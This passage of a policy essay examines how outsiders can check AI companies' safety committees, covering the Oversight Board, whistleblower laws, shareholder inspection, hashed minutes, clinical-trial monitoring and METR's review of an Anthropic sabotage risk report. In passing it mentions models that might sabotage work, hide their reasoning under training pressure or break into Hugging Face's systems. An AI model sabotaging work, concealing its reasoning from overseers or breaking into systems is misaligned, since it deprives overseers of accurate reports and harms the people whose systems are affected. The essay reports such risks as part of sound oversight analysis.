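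A month later, the board announced more funding, which it said would secure its operations through 2028. Paolo Carozza, one of the board's co-chairs, presented the money as proof of Meta's commitment in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding*. Reuters put the sum at $13 million, less than half of the $30 million a year that Meta had promised in 2024.

When the board had six years of funding in hand, members could displease Meta without worrying much about the next payment. With about two years left, they have more reason to worry. There is little sign so far that this has made them timid, and the board's criticism of Meta in September and October 2026 was as blunt as ever. But outsiders couldn't tell if members had toned down a recommendation in private.

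Yoshino concedes the point about money, and said on the podcast that if the board were starting today, several companies would pay for it. The board approached other companies, but they turned it down, partly because they saw it as belonging to Meta. Some told Yoshino that they already read the board's opinions for free and saw no need to pay. Publishing its reasoning makes the board easier to check, but it also gives other companies less reason to fund it.

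The board now hopes to work with AI companies. In July 2026 it published tests of how ten AI models handle political criticism, but no other company had publicly shown interest in working with it, according to Engadget's *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression*. Meta had so far declined to go ahead with the board's plan to work for other companies, according to GigaLaw's *Meta's Oversight Board Considering Changes Based on AI*.

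### Few cases and no signatures

Critics also say that the board decides too little. Users sent it about 524,000 requests between October 2020 and June 2021, and it has issued a little over 200 decisions in total. It can't review WhatsApp or private messages. Kate Klonick, a law professor who studied the board's creation from inside Facebook, called this criticism misguided on the podcast, because many of the disputed removals are plain errors that Meta readily reverses. Yoshino agreed that the board's recommendations have mattered more than its binding rulings. He said the board sees Meta through a "keyhole", but still sees more than anyone else outside the company.

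That is a reasonable defense, but it means that Meta is free to ignore the board's most effective power. Klonick also said that senior people at Meta who once tried to get rid of the board now like it, in part because it does hard thinking for the policy team. Their approval could mean that they respect good advice, or that the board no longer causes them much trouble.

The lack of signatures on the board's rulings is harder to defend. A judge who signs opinions builds a record that others can criticize, but readers of the board's rulings can't tell whether a particular member nearly always sides with Meta. They also can't tell whether a panelist had a conflict of interest, because the board generally doesn't name members who sit out a case.

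The board's safety argument for anonymity is serious, though. In 2023 it told Meta to remove a video in which Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Sen, threatened his opponents with violence. Yoshino recalled that members feared Hun Sen would shut down the country's internet or expel Facebook. Cambodia's government barred 22 board members from the country, but might have barred only the five panelists if it had known who they were. Anonymity spread the retaliation over all the members, and probably made it easier for a panelist with family in the region to vote freely. The Zurich experiment also suggests that named votes can discourage members from sharing what they know.

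### What a body that reviews AI models could borrow

Yoshino and Lemos want AI companies to set up bodies with irrevocable funding, fixed terms and published reasons, and to answer those bodies' recommendations in public. Most of this would transfer easily, but the deadline for answering would need to change. A reply 60 days after a ruling is useless if the company releases the model on the second day, so the company should have to answer before the release.

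The board's way of choosing cases would not transfer to a body that rules on model releases. The board can pick one post out of thousands, spend four months on it and hope that Meta learns from the result. If the board gets a post wrong, Meta can usually restore it or take it down later. A single model can reach everyone at once, and nobody can recall what people have learned from it or built with it. A release body would have to review every major model quickly, and its ruling on each would matter far more than any precedent. The board's 30-day urgent procedure is the closest equivalent, but it omits review by the full board, which a decision of this size most needs.

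Hidden panels would not work for a committee as small as OpenAI's SSC, since everybody knows who took part. The committee could still publish unsigned dissents, but with only four members, colleagues and managers would often guess who had written one. Anonymity would therefore protect members from the public better than from the company.

Dangerous evidence is a bigger obstacle to publication. The board could quote the councillor's fake remarks in full because reading them in a ruling is unlikely to harm anyone, but a committee that delayed a model because the model could break into hospital networks could not publish the method. The committee could adapt the board's privacy rule by giving the company a few days to request the removal of specific dangerous details, with no right to alter the conclusions. However, it is fairly easy to tell whether a sentence identifies a private person, and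 much harder to tell whether a technical detail would help an attacker. A company could claim that almost any embarrassing detail is dangerous, so the committee or an outside expert would have to make the final decision on each cut.

The tally of unanswered questions needs the least adaptation. After each major release, the SSC could publish how many questions it had asked, how many OpenAI's managers had declined to answer, and on what grounds. It could describe the subjects broadly enough to reveal nothing useful to an attacker. Since the cross-check case showed that a company can answer a question and still mislead, the committee would also need its own staff to test some of the answers.

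## What do leaks, whistleblowers and courts do to confidential oversight?

The Oversight Board asked Facebook about cross-check, but the public learned how far the system reached only from a whistleblower's documents. Much of what outsiders know about AI companies' safety bodies also came from leaks, lawsuits or official demands. Members of these bodies know this, and it affects what they put in writing.

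### Where the secrecy comes from

Directors must keep their company's confidences even if they never sign an agreement, because courts treat this as part of their legal duty of loyalty. A director who tells a reporter how colleagues voted risks a lawsuit, but can still vote no and ask for the objection to be recorded in the minutes. Advisers and employees usually owe secrecy under a contract instead, so the terms vary, and DeepMind Health's reviewers had no such contract.

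Lawyer-client privilege covers confidential communications in which a company seeks or receives legal advice, and opponents in court generally can't obtain them. It doesn't cover the underlying facts, so emailing a failed safety test's results to a lawyer doesn't make those results privileged. The privilege belongs to the company, so its current leaders decide whether to give it up. When WilmerHale finished its inquiry into Altman's removal, OpenAI's new board held that power, not the directors who had fired him.

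A nondisclosure agreement forbids people to reveal confidential information. A nondisparagement agreement forbids criticism, even when the criticism rests on public facts.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to sign lifelong nondisparagement agreements, and that those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo refused and put nearly $2 million at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). After the press coverage, OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's vested equity and released most former employees from the agreements. Altman said he had not known about the threat to equity. Vox then published company documents signed by Altman that gave OpenAI broad powers to reclaim it.

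Departing employees are some of the best sources a safety committee could have, because they know the work and no longer need a promotion. OpenAI's exit agreements targeted public criticism, but someone afraid of losing $2 million might also hesitate to call a director. If Altman really didn't know about the terms, he learned of them from the press rather than through any internal channel.

The next month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help because many of the risks they feared came from conduct that was not yet illegal. They wanted an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert organization, and claimed a right to go public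 only where no adequate process existed.

Companies have since published more about their internal channels. OpenAI released a policy on raising concerns later in 2024. In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised that no nondisparagement clause would stop people from raising safety concerns or disclosing that the clause existed. Staff could anonymously report breaches of the policy to the executive in charge of it, and complaints about that executive could go to a director. The executive would pass other reports to the directors only after finding them substantiated and material, so the directors depended heavily on one person's judgment.

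A written policy also can't settle whether a company punished somebody for speaking up. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised child-safety concerns. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues, who campaign for stronger protections, point out that almost nobody can prove whether this was retaliation.

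### What shareholders can inspect

Delaware law, which governs both Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit company, lets stockholders inspect corporate records before they sue. They need a proper purpose, such as investigating mismanagement, and a "credible basis" for suspecting wrongdoing. Since the state narrowed this right in 2025, stockholders can usually get only formal records, such as minutes and the papers that directors received.

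Emails between directors are harder to get. According to Mondaq, a court can order the "functional equivalent" of minutes if the company has none. The court's definition, quoted by the law firm Reed Smith, requires documents that would teach a reasonable reader substantially the same things as minutes would. Where minutes exist, a stockholder must show a compelling need for anything more. Access to emails was the exception even before the change, as Morris James' *Scarantino v. The Trade Desk, Inc* (2026) explains.

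Leaks can strengthen a stockholder's case for seeing a company's records. In 2023 and 2024, newspapers reported that Shari Redstone, who controlled the media company Paramount, was offering buyers control of it while seeking a premium for her own side's shares. Rhode Island's public pension fund asked to see Paramount's records, and its lawyers at Prickett Jones (2026) relied on that reporting. On March 25, 2026, Delaware's Supreme Court ruled 3–2 in the fund's favor, according to Akin's *Delaware Supreme Court Signals Flexibility In Section 220 Actions* (2026). The law firm McCarter & English notes that the decision lets stockholders use reporting based on confidential sources to help show a credible basis for suspecting wrongdoing.

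In another Paramount case soon afterward, a magistrate went further and gave a stockholder access to informal board materials because a *New York Times* article contradicted the formal minutes (Skadden, 2026).

Suppose a newspaper reported that two members of an AI company's safety committee had objected to a launch, while the minutes recorded a unanimous approval. A stockholder could use the article to argue for access to the members' emails. Even if the stockholder won, the public might not learn much, since companies can usually insist that stockholders keep inspected records confidential. But the directors would have to answer to a stockholder who had read the emails as well as the minutes.

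Delaware gives a company's directors their own right to inspect its records, but at OpenAI the SSC's chair may not be a director of the company. The chair would have to rely on the access that the California memorandum guarantees, or ask the nonprofit to use its rights as a stockholder.

### Lawsuits and official demands

Once a lawsuit is under way, each side can demand relevant documents and question witnesses under oath. This gives much wider access than a stockholder's inspection, and it is how Musk's case revealed so much about OpenAI's old board.

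Regulators can seek documents and testimony before anyone sues. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) does this in nonpublic investigations through civil investigative demands, which resemble subpoenas, according to the New Hampshire Banking Department's *FTC authorizes compulsory process for AI-related products and services*. In October 2026 an FTC spokesperson confirmed that the agency had sent these demands to Anthropic and OpenAI, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

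Each company received about 50 pages of demands, covering security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports that on October 26 the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. People at other AI companies, whom the FTC did not name, received similar demands. A group of states had opened their own investigation of OpenAI in June (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm*).

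A safety committee's records of an incident would probably fall within the FTC's demands. But the agency was using its power over unfair or deceptive business practices, which clearly covers a company that lied to customers about its safeguards but may not cover a committee that honestly approved a dangerous model on weak evidence.

Officials can also have their own motives. Curi reports that Anthropic warned investors it would probably keep facing disproportionate government scrutiny. Whether or not that warning is fair, managers who believe it have a reason to be careful about what they write down.

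### Writing less down

Suppose an engineer doubts a test result before a launch. A memo would help the safety committee, but it could leak to a newspaper or become evidence in a lawsuit three years later. So the engineer phones a committee member instead. The member tells only two colleagues, because each extra person might leak, and the three of them settle the matter over disappearing messages.

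Committee members who avoid writing things down for fear of leaks or lawsuits are acting sensibly, but they leave the committee without a record of its decisions. A new member can't find out why the committee attached a condition to a launch, and nobody can check whether the company met it. If the model later causes harm, a member who pushed for another test can't prove it. Sutskever sent OpenAI's directors a disappearing email out of a similar fear.

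The best evidence that companies try to keep internal discussions from courts comes from Google's antitrust cases. In 2023 a federal judge hearing a suit by the game company Epic found that Google had let employees decide whether to save many of their chats, which were otherwise deleted after 24 hours, despite its duty to preserve evidence. The judge later let jurors infer that the lost chats would have hurt Google's case. The US Justice Department separately accused Google of training staff to copy lawyers into sensitive emails so that it could claim privilege. These cases were about competition, and there is no comparable study of safety committees.

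Courts can punish a company for destroying evidence once it expects a lawsuit, but they can do little about a conversation that nobody recorded. The Federal Reserve avoided this problem in its formal meetings because staff taped them.

Delaware's inspection rules, by contrast, encourage companies to keep proper minutes, because a company that has them has a better chance of keeping its emails private. In August 2026 a magistrate found grounds to investigate how the directors of Dayforce, a software company, had deliberated over a merger, according to Mondaq. After such rulings, lawyers will presumably tell directors to keep better minutes. But minutes that lawyers draft as a defense tend to record that the directors considered the risks and omit which director was worried, so a company could end up with fewer useful records even if it keeps more formal ones.

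### What California's law protects

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the main US law written for whistleblowers at AI companies. It applies to "frontier developers", which train models using more than a set amount of computing power. They may not retaliate against "covered employees" or use a contract to silence them. Covered employees are staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. FindLaw reproduces the whistleblower rules.

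Covered employees can report a breach of SB 53, or a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. They can report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. If an employee shows that the report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

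A risk counts as "catastrophic" only if it involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. The fired OpenAI executive's child-safety concerns would probably not qualify. Sayidali and colleagues also doubt that existing law would have protected an employee who warned the government about OpenAI's models before the models broke into Hugging Face's systems.

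California's general whistleblower law fills part of the gap by protecting any employee who reports a violation of the law. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that such violations now include misleading statements by the largest developers about catastrophic risks. An engineer could therefore tell the attorney general that a company had published a false account of its safety rules, even if no one was in danger.

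Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must send monthly updates to each person who files a report, and share the reports and their responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter. An officer or director accused of wrongdoing in a report does not receive that report or the response to it.

This does not guarantee that a report reaches the body that oversees safety. At OpenAI, a report must go to the company's directors, but the SSC is part of the nonprofit. The SSC's chair should still see it because, under the memorandum, the chair is to receive whatever safety information the board gets. Anthropic's trustees are not directors, so SB 53 does not entitle them to reports, and they would have to use their own right to request information. The chief executive would normally see every report except those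 about the chief executive.

LawAI notes other weaknesses. A company's own lawyers could run the channel, and nothing expressly stops the company from trying to work out who used it. The fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, though an employee can also sue for damages.

### Protection elsewhere, and for members

Illinois has copied most of this in a law that takes effect in January 2027. California already requires the same monthly and quarterly updates as Illinois, though Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) presents Illinois's anonymous channel as an advance on California's. New York's AI safety law has no whistleblower rules, but the state's general whistleblower law already covers contractors as well as employees, and dangers to the public as well as crimes.

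Congress has been considering an AI Whistleblower Protection Act since May 2025. It would protect people who report a "substantial and specific danger" to regulators or Congress, without requiring a minimum number of deaths. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis*, object to wording that covers a danger only if the company failed to "appropriately respond" to it. A company could cite even a cosmetic response to argue that the whistleblower was not protected.

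The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive covers far more people than California's law, including contractors, shareholders and non-executive members of a company's governing bodies. LawAI notes that it also protects whistleblowers' relatives, which California's law does not. From August 2026, the EU's AI Act applies the directive to breaches of the Act. To be protected, people must report a breach of EU law, not merely a danger, but the Act requires developers of the most powerful models to manage serious risks, so the two will often overlap.

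| Who reports | California | Proposed federal act | EU directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety employee | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Other employee | Covered for violations of the law only | Covered | Covered |
| Contractor | Generally not covered | Covered | Covered |
| Outside evaluator's staff | Not covered | Generally not covered | Probably covered |
| Director or committee member | Not covered | Not covered unless also an employee or contractor | Covered |
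| Trustee, as at Anthropic | Not covered | Probably not covered | Unclear |

The gaps in California's whistleblower protections were partly a choice. Early drafts of SB 53 protected contractors, according to the San Francisco Public Press, and the bill's sponsor later could not recall key details of the last-minute changes. The gap for outside evaluators matters more now that OpenAI is giving four organizations inside access. Their staff might notice that a company had reported only its flattering test results, but SB 53 doesn't protect them because they don't work for that company.

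Whistleblowers have lost cases before because of narrow legal definitions. Gitau and colleagues report that the US Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 complaints under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, many because the complainant worked for a subsidiary rather than the listed company. OpenAI's split between a nonprofit and a company could cause a similar problem if the nonprofit hired investigators for the SSC, because they would be overseeing a company that did not employ them.

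Directors and trustees need protection less than employees do, because most have other jobs. But a member who tells the attorney general that colleagues ignored a warning may still lose the seat or face a claim for breach of confidence. A 2016 federal law removes one risk by letting any individual disclose trade secrets in confidence to an official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law, though it doesn't protect a member who thinks a decision was reckless but legal.

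### Telling a regulator and telling a reporter

None of the US protections described here clearly covers someone who goes to the press. A regulator can keep a report confidential and demand the rest of the file, whereas a reporter usually has to work with what the source provides. But regulators may be unable to act on what they learn. LawAI points out that California's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene over a danger when no law has been broken.

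The best argument for leaks is that OpenAI gave up its exit agreements because of press coverage, and no regulator or safety committee is known to have forced it to. Leaks may also deter misconduct. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* argues that whistleblower protections make a company's statements more credible, because deception is more likely to be exposed.

The people who leak are not a random sample of insiders. Suppose a committee makes 100 decisions, of which ten are bad. Insiders leak half of the bad ones and a tenth of the 90 sound ones, because those angered somebody. The public hears about 14 decisions, nine of them sound, and never hears about five of the bad ones. A regulator with access to the records could probably tell which of the 14 were bad, but a newspaper reader mostly could not.

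Compilations of leaks have the same bias, because committee members who think a review went well seldom file a complaint or write an open letter. For example, two watchdog groups assembled "The OpenAI Files" from legal complaints, press reports, social media posts and open letters (Nolan, 2025, *New 'OpenAI Files' report sheds light on deep leadership concerns*).

Leaks also damage trust inside a company, as the dispute over the researchers OpenAI dismissed suggests. If frightened staff tell a safety committee less, the committee will make worse decisions, which gives people more reason to leak.

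Some leaks pose a much greater security risk than others. Disclosing the exit agreements, Sutskever's memo and Axon's 8–4 vote embarrassed the companies, but it would not have helped anyone build a weapon or break into a network. A leaked description of the cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found could do serious harm. An insider who copies a whole folder in a hurry may not know whether it contains such dangerous material.

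## How can outsiders check a body without reading its minutes?

A company can give outsiders a better check than leaks do by deciding in advance what to disclose and to whom. Leaks show only what an unhappy insider happened to copy. Disclosure methods differ in what they let outsiders confirm and in how much they discourage members from speaking freely.

### Rules, reasons and counts

Publishing a body's rules hardly discourages candor, because the rules record nobody's opinion. An outsider who has the charter, the contracts behind it and the terms for overriding the body can work out the full extent of the body's powers, but not whether it has used them. It is harder to know whether any documents are missing. For years Anthropic's charter referred to agreements that outsiders couldn't read, and the SSC's approval right still rests on an unpublished contract. A company could publish a signed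 statement that no other agreement changes the body's powers. If that turned out to be false, shareholders and officials would have a specific false statement to pursue.

Published reasons let specialists outside the company test an argument. If a committee approves a model because the company's monitoring will catch misuse, a researcher who knows how to evade that kind of monitoring can object. But outsiders can't confirm that the stated reason was the real one. Unsigned dissents, like those of Meta's Oversight Board, make a false reason riskier to publish. They also reduce candor more than published reasons alone, since a member who expects a dissent to appear in print may soften it, or drop it in return for a change in the wording.

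A committee could also publish what evidence would have changed its decision, such as a particular test result. It doesn't have to attribute this statement to any member, and outsiders can compare it with what they later learn about the model.

A yearly report could state how many models the committee reviewed, how many it delayed, and how many of its questions managers declined to answer. Accurate figures would show that the committee meets and sometimes says no, and an insider could expose false ones fairly easily. The figures can't prove that the committee has good judgment, and they depend heavily on definitions. Kolter's figure of two delays at OpenAI, for example, leaves out the times the committee held up a model by asking for more data. A company could also keep the number of delays down by withdrawing a doubtful model before the formal review.

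Publishing counts of a committee's decisions does little to discourage candor, but it might change what the committee does. If every delay makes the news and moves the share price, a chair may prefer to talk privately with managers instead of holding a formal vote. Publishing the figures once a year, without naming models, would reduce the pressure to avoid formal votes.

### Opening the minutes later

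Publishing minutes after a delay would let the public judge how carefully members argued, which it can't do from rules, reasons and counts. The Federal Reserve's transcripts suggest that this would also make meetings stiffer. The minutes would still leave out whatever members settled by phone. After five years, the model would be obsolete and the members would probably have moved on, so the minutes would help a future committee more than anyone who wanted to stop a bad release.

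A company that promises to open its minutes in five years could edit them before then. It can make any edit detectable with a cryptographic commitment, which relies on a hash function, a procedure that turns a text of any length into a short string of characters. The widely used function SHA-256 always produces 64 characters, and a tiny change to the text produces a completely different string. For example, the string for "hello" begins with 2cf24dba, while the string for "Hello" begins with 185f8db3. Nobody has published a practical way to recover a text from its SHA-256 string, or to find two texts that produce the same string.

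Suppose a safety committee approves a model on March 3, and its minutes record that two of the four members wanted another week of testing.

1. The secretary adds a salt, which is a long random number, to the end of the minutes.
2. The secretary runs the minutes and the salt through SHA-256 and publishes the resulting 64 characters the same day. The minutes and the salt stay locked away.
3. Eighteen months later, an auditor receives both, runs them through SHA-256 and compares the result with the published string.

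If the strings match, the auditor knows that this is the text the committee had on March 3, because changing "two" to "one" since then would have produced a different string.

The salt keeps outsiders from working out the minutes by guessing. Minutes can be short and predictable, so without a salt an outsider could write out a few likely versions, hash each one and see which matched. A salt of 128 random bits has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values. At a trillion guesses a second, trying them all with one version of the minutes would take about 10^19 years.

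A match doesn't show that the minutes were honest or complete on March 3. The secretary could have left out the two doubters from the start. A company could also write two versions, publish a string for each and reveal only the flattering one. The committee can prevent this by numbering its meetings and copying the previous string into each new set of minutes, so that an auditor would notice a missing or extra record. If the company loses the salt, nobody can check the minutes against the string, so an auditor should treat a lost salt as a failed check.

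Members lose very little candor when the committee publishes a hash of its minutes, because the string reveals nothing about what they said. But they can't tidy up the record afterwards, which some company lawyers will dislike. Anthropic and OpenAI have not named the algorithms in which their models found weaknesses, so a cautious committee might publish hashes from two unrelated functions.

### How clinical trials do it

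Medicine has long used committees that deliberate in secret and still tell others something useful. One example is the data monitoring committee, a team of experts who review a clinical trial's results while the trial is running. The committee recommends that the sponsor, usually a drug company, continue, modify or stop the trial, according to the law firm Hall Render (2024). US regulations require a committee only for certain emergency research on patients who can't give consent, but sponsors of many large trials set one up anyway. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued guidance on these committees in 2006 and proposed a replacement in a draft, *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024).

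The sponsor and the committee first agree on a written charter. CTTI, a partnership that the FDA and Duke University founded to improve clinical trials, recommends doing this before the first patient enrolls. Advarra's *The Data Monitoring Committee Charter Is Now a Strategic Governance Document* says the charter determines who may attend which session and who prepares the reports. A separate group of statisticians then prepares them. CTTI says that these statisticians and the committee should see all the data by treatment group from the start, and that the committee should be able to ask for extra analyses.

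Meetings have two parts. In the open session, the sponsor's staff can discuss matters such as how quickly patients are enrolling. After they leave, the committee meets in closed session to look at whether patients on the new drug are doing better or worse than the others. Neither the sponsor nor the trial's steering committee sees this comparison. Clinical Leader (2024) reports that the FDA wants the steering committee kept "blinded to outcomes by study arm". Early results can be flukes, and a sponsor that saw them might change the trial to suit its product.

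After a trial's monitoring committee meets in closed session, the sponsor hears its recommendation but not the data behind it. A recommendation to "continue as planned" is meant to reveal almost nothing, and the FDA's 2006 guidance recommends keeping the minutes of closed sessions confidential until the trial is over. A committee that has raised no concern may still have seen something worrying. The law firm King & Spalding notes that the FDA leaves safety reporting to the sponsor's own staff, and that a committee may need stronger evidence before it raises a concern with the sponsor.

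An AI safety committee could copy much of this. A trial's charter is written before the first patient enrolls, and OpenAI could likewise have written down what a "Critical" model needed before it had one to sell. The separate statisticians may be the most useful part, because a committee that gets its evidence from people outside management, and can order further tests, depends much less on what managers choose to show it.

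Unlike a trial committee, which keeps secrets from the company, an AI company's committee mostly keeps them from outsiders, and this is an important flaw in the analogy. An AI company can hardly avoid seeing the results of its own safety tests, because it runs most of them and needs them to improve the model. It also rarely has anything like a control group, or a rule set in advance for how bad a result must be before the committee intervenes.

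A trial committee's private judgment is also provisional, because the sponsor usually can't sell the drug until the FDA has examined the full results. But an AI company in the US can generally release a model once its own people approve it.

### What companies must tell officials

Regulators could fill part of that gap, because they can read material that the public can't. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish an annual safety framework that documents their governance structures, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that developers must post a report before they offer a new frontier model to others and send assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law firm ZwillGen explains that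 the largest developers' report on each model must summarize the risk assessments and disclose whether outside evaluators took part.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, follows California's law closely but sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents. In the EU, companies can use the voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI to meet their binding duties under the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, and Meta refused.

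| | What the public gets | What officials get | What the company may cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A yearly framework and a report on each new model | Summaries of risks from internal use; most serious incidents within 15 days | Trade secrets and details that affect cybersecurity, public safety or national security |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as in California | Incidents within 72 hours, to a new office in the Department of Financial Services | Much the same as in California |
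| EU code of practice | Summaries, where these help others assess or reduce the risks | The full framework and a report on each model; serious incidents within 2 to 15 days | Sensitive details in the public summaries; almost nothing in the versions for officials |

The EU's approach to redaction is stronger than California's, because EU officials normally receive the full text and can compare it with the public summary. In California, a company that cuts something from a published document must describe and justify the cut as far as it safely can. It must also keep the full version for five years, but the law doesn't require anyone to look at it.

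Incident reports are even more secret. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) notes that they are exempt from California's public records law, although officials can share them with the legislature, the governor and federal agencies. Starting in 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly summary of incidents that doesn't identify the companies. This confidentiality should encourage fuller reporting, since companies have less reason to fear bad publicity. But outsiders won't learn from the summary whether a particular safety committee heard about an incident in time.

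These duties mostly concern risks and incidents, so they don't make members of a safety committee much less candid, but officials also don't learn much about the committee. A framework under SB 53 might state that a committee reviews every major model, but the company doesn't have to report what the committee decided or who disagreed.

### How METR reviewed a report with parts blacked out

An attestation by a reviewer with full access can cover more than a required report, because the reviewer can ask follow-up questions. In 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk that the company's Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models would sabotage people's work. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) describes the exercise as practice for obligations the company might take on later.

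METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes the procedure in unusual detail. On August 20, Anthropic gave a small METR team a draft of the report with the proposed redactions and replacement text, and soon afterward a draft of an internal review by Anthropic staff. METR was to comment publicly on both the report's argument and the redactions.

METR then sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of assumptions that its assessment would rely on. One was that nobody had withheld information that researchers would consider essential for judging the models' dangerous abilities. Anthropic had to confirm or deny each assumption and explain its answer. METR also asked the company to let its employees read the answers, which made a false answer riskier because any of several hundred people might recognize it.

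As another check on the answers, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen them. Anthropic invited volunteers, and METR could privately contact the volunteers and other staff. METR had completed only one interview by the time it published. That interview revealed no substantial inconsistencies, which is weak evidence, but the method is sound.

The written questions achieved more. Anthropic at first answered that its training put negligible pressure on the models' written reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to hide what it is doing. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. An outsider who read only the first draft could not have found this mistake, and Anthropic's staff apparently hadn't found it until METR asked.

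METR judged the redactions on four criteria:

- what kind of material Anthropic had cut, and how much
- whether METR agreed with the public reasons for the cuts
- whether the cuts balanced the company's interests fairly against the public's
- whether the missing material affected any of METR's disagreements with the report

Anthropic had made fairly small cuts, mostly about how it trained its models and how they differed, and had marked each in place. METR found the cuts justified. It said that only those about differences in capability between models mattered to its assessment, and recommended that Anthropic summarize them. The final report included more about these differences. Readers therefore know where the gaps are, what kind of information is missing, and which gaps affected METR's assessment.

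Some of the procedure still required trust. METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much computing power had gone into the models, and it could not publish the checklist answers. A nondisclosure agreement let Anthropic review METR's text before publication. METR says Anthropic changed nothing and that both sides understood the review as a check for confidential information, not for unwelcome conclusions.

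A company can avoid redacting information by leaving it out of a report entirely, and a review of the redactions may not catch the omission. In its later *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covered Claude Opus 4.6, METR examined five redactions. It suggested a fuller label for one and thought Anthropic could have published some of another with little downside. Anthropic had also privately given METR information that was not in the report, and METR did not assess whether it should have been.

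METR examined a company's argument about its models, and nobody has published a comparable review of a safety committee. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's trustees could have requested an outside review of the company's August 2026 risk report but had not done so. METR reviewed two sections of the company's report anyway, in October and November.

The same procedure would suit a committee. A reviewer could read the minutes and the papers behind them, then attest that the committee met before the release, received all the important test results, and published reasons that matched its discussion. The checklist could ask managers to confirm that they kept nothing relevant from the committee, and the reviewer could interview members one at a time. The reviewer still couldn't attest to conversations that left no record, unless a member mentioned them.

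Members would probably speak almost as freely if one discreet reader with no say over their reappointment saw the minutes. The larger drawbacks are that a company may lose privilege in US courts over a document it shows to an outside auditor, and that every reviewer is another place from which secrets can leak. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, although it believed they had reached nothing sensitive.

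### Auditors on the way

Outside checking will soon become more common. On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: controls on the models, an internal team to check the controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. The committee receives reports from everyone else and must make sure the company fixes what they find. The accord creates no legal duty, though President Trump called it morally binding.

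On December 3, the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by the end of the year, and to have minimum standards for their controls by January 31, 2027. They also "aim" to have a board committee meet by that date to review compliance, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. None of the dated commitments requires a company to publish what its auditor finds.

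The accord also leaves the board committee unchecked. If an auditor reports a serious problem and the committee ignores it, nobody outside the company has to be told. The auditor could publish how many problems it had reported and how many the company had fixed within six months. Outsiders could learn a good deal about the committee from those two numbers, which would be of little use to an attacker.

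*We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's. They would verify that Anthropic keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess how it trains models as well as the finished products. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) included embedded evaluators among five principles for a US law.

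An evaluator who tests only finished models will find some problems too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo stands to gain from embedded evaluation, but the point is sound, and it applies equally to a committee that hears about a model only when managers want to release it.

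Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun work under this arrangement and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team works in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, and that Anthropic can require it to redact some sensitive findings. OpenAI signed agreements with its four assessors on November 16. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of Altman's September pledge to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access.

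Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report it. The company wrote that the evaluators could follow its decisions about how to build and deploy models. If they could also follow what the board's safety committee saw and decided, they could attest to the committee's work as well as to the models.

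### Does a paid auditor only move the problem?

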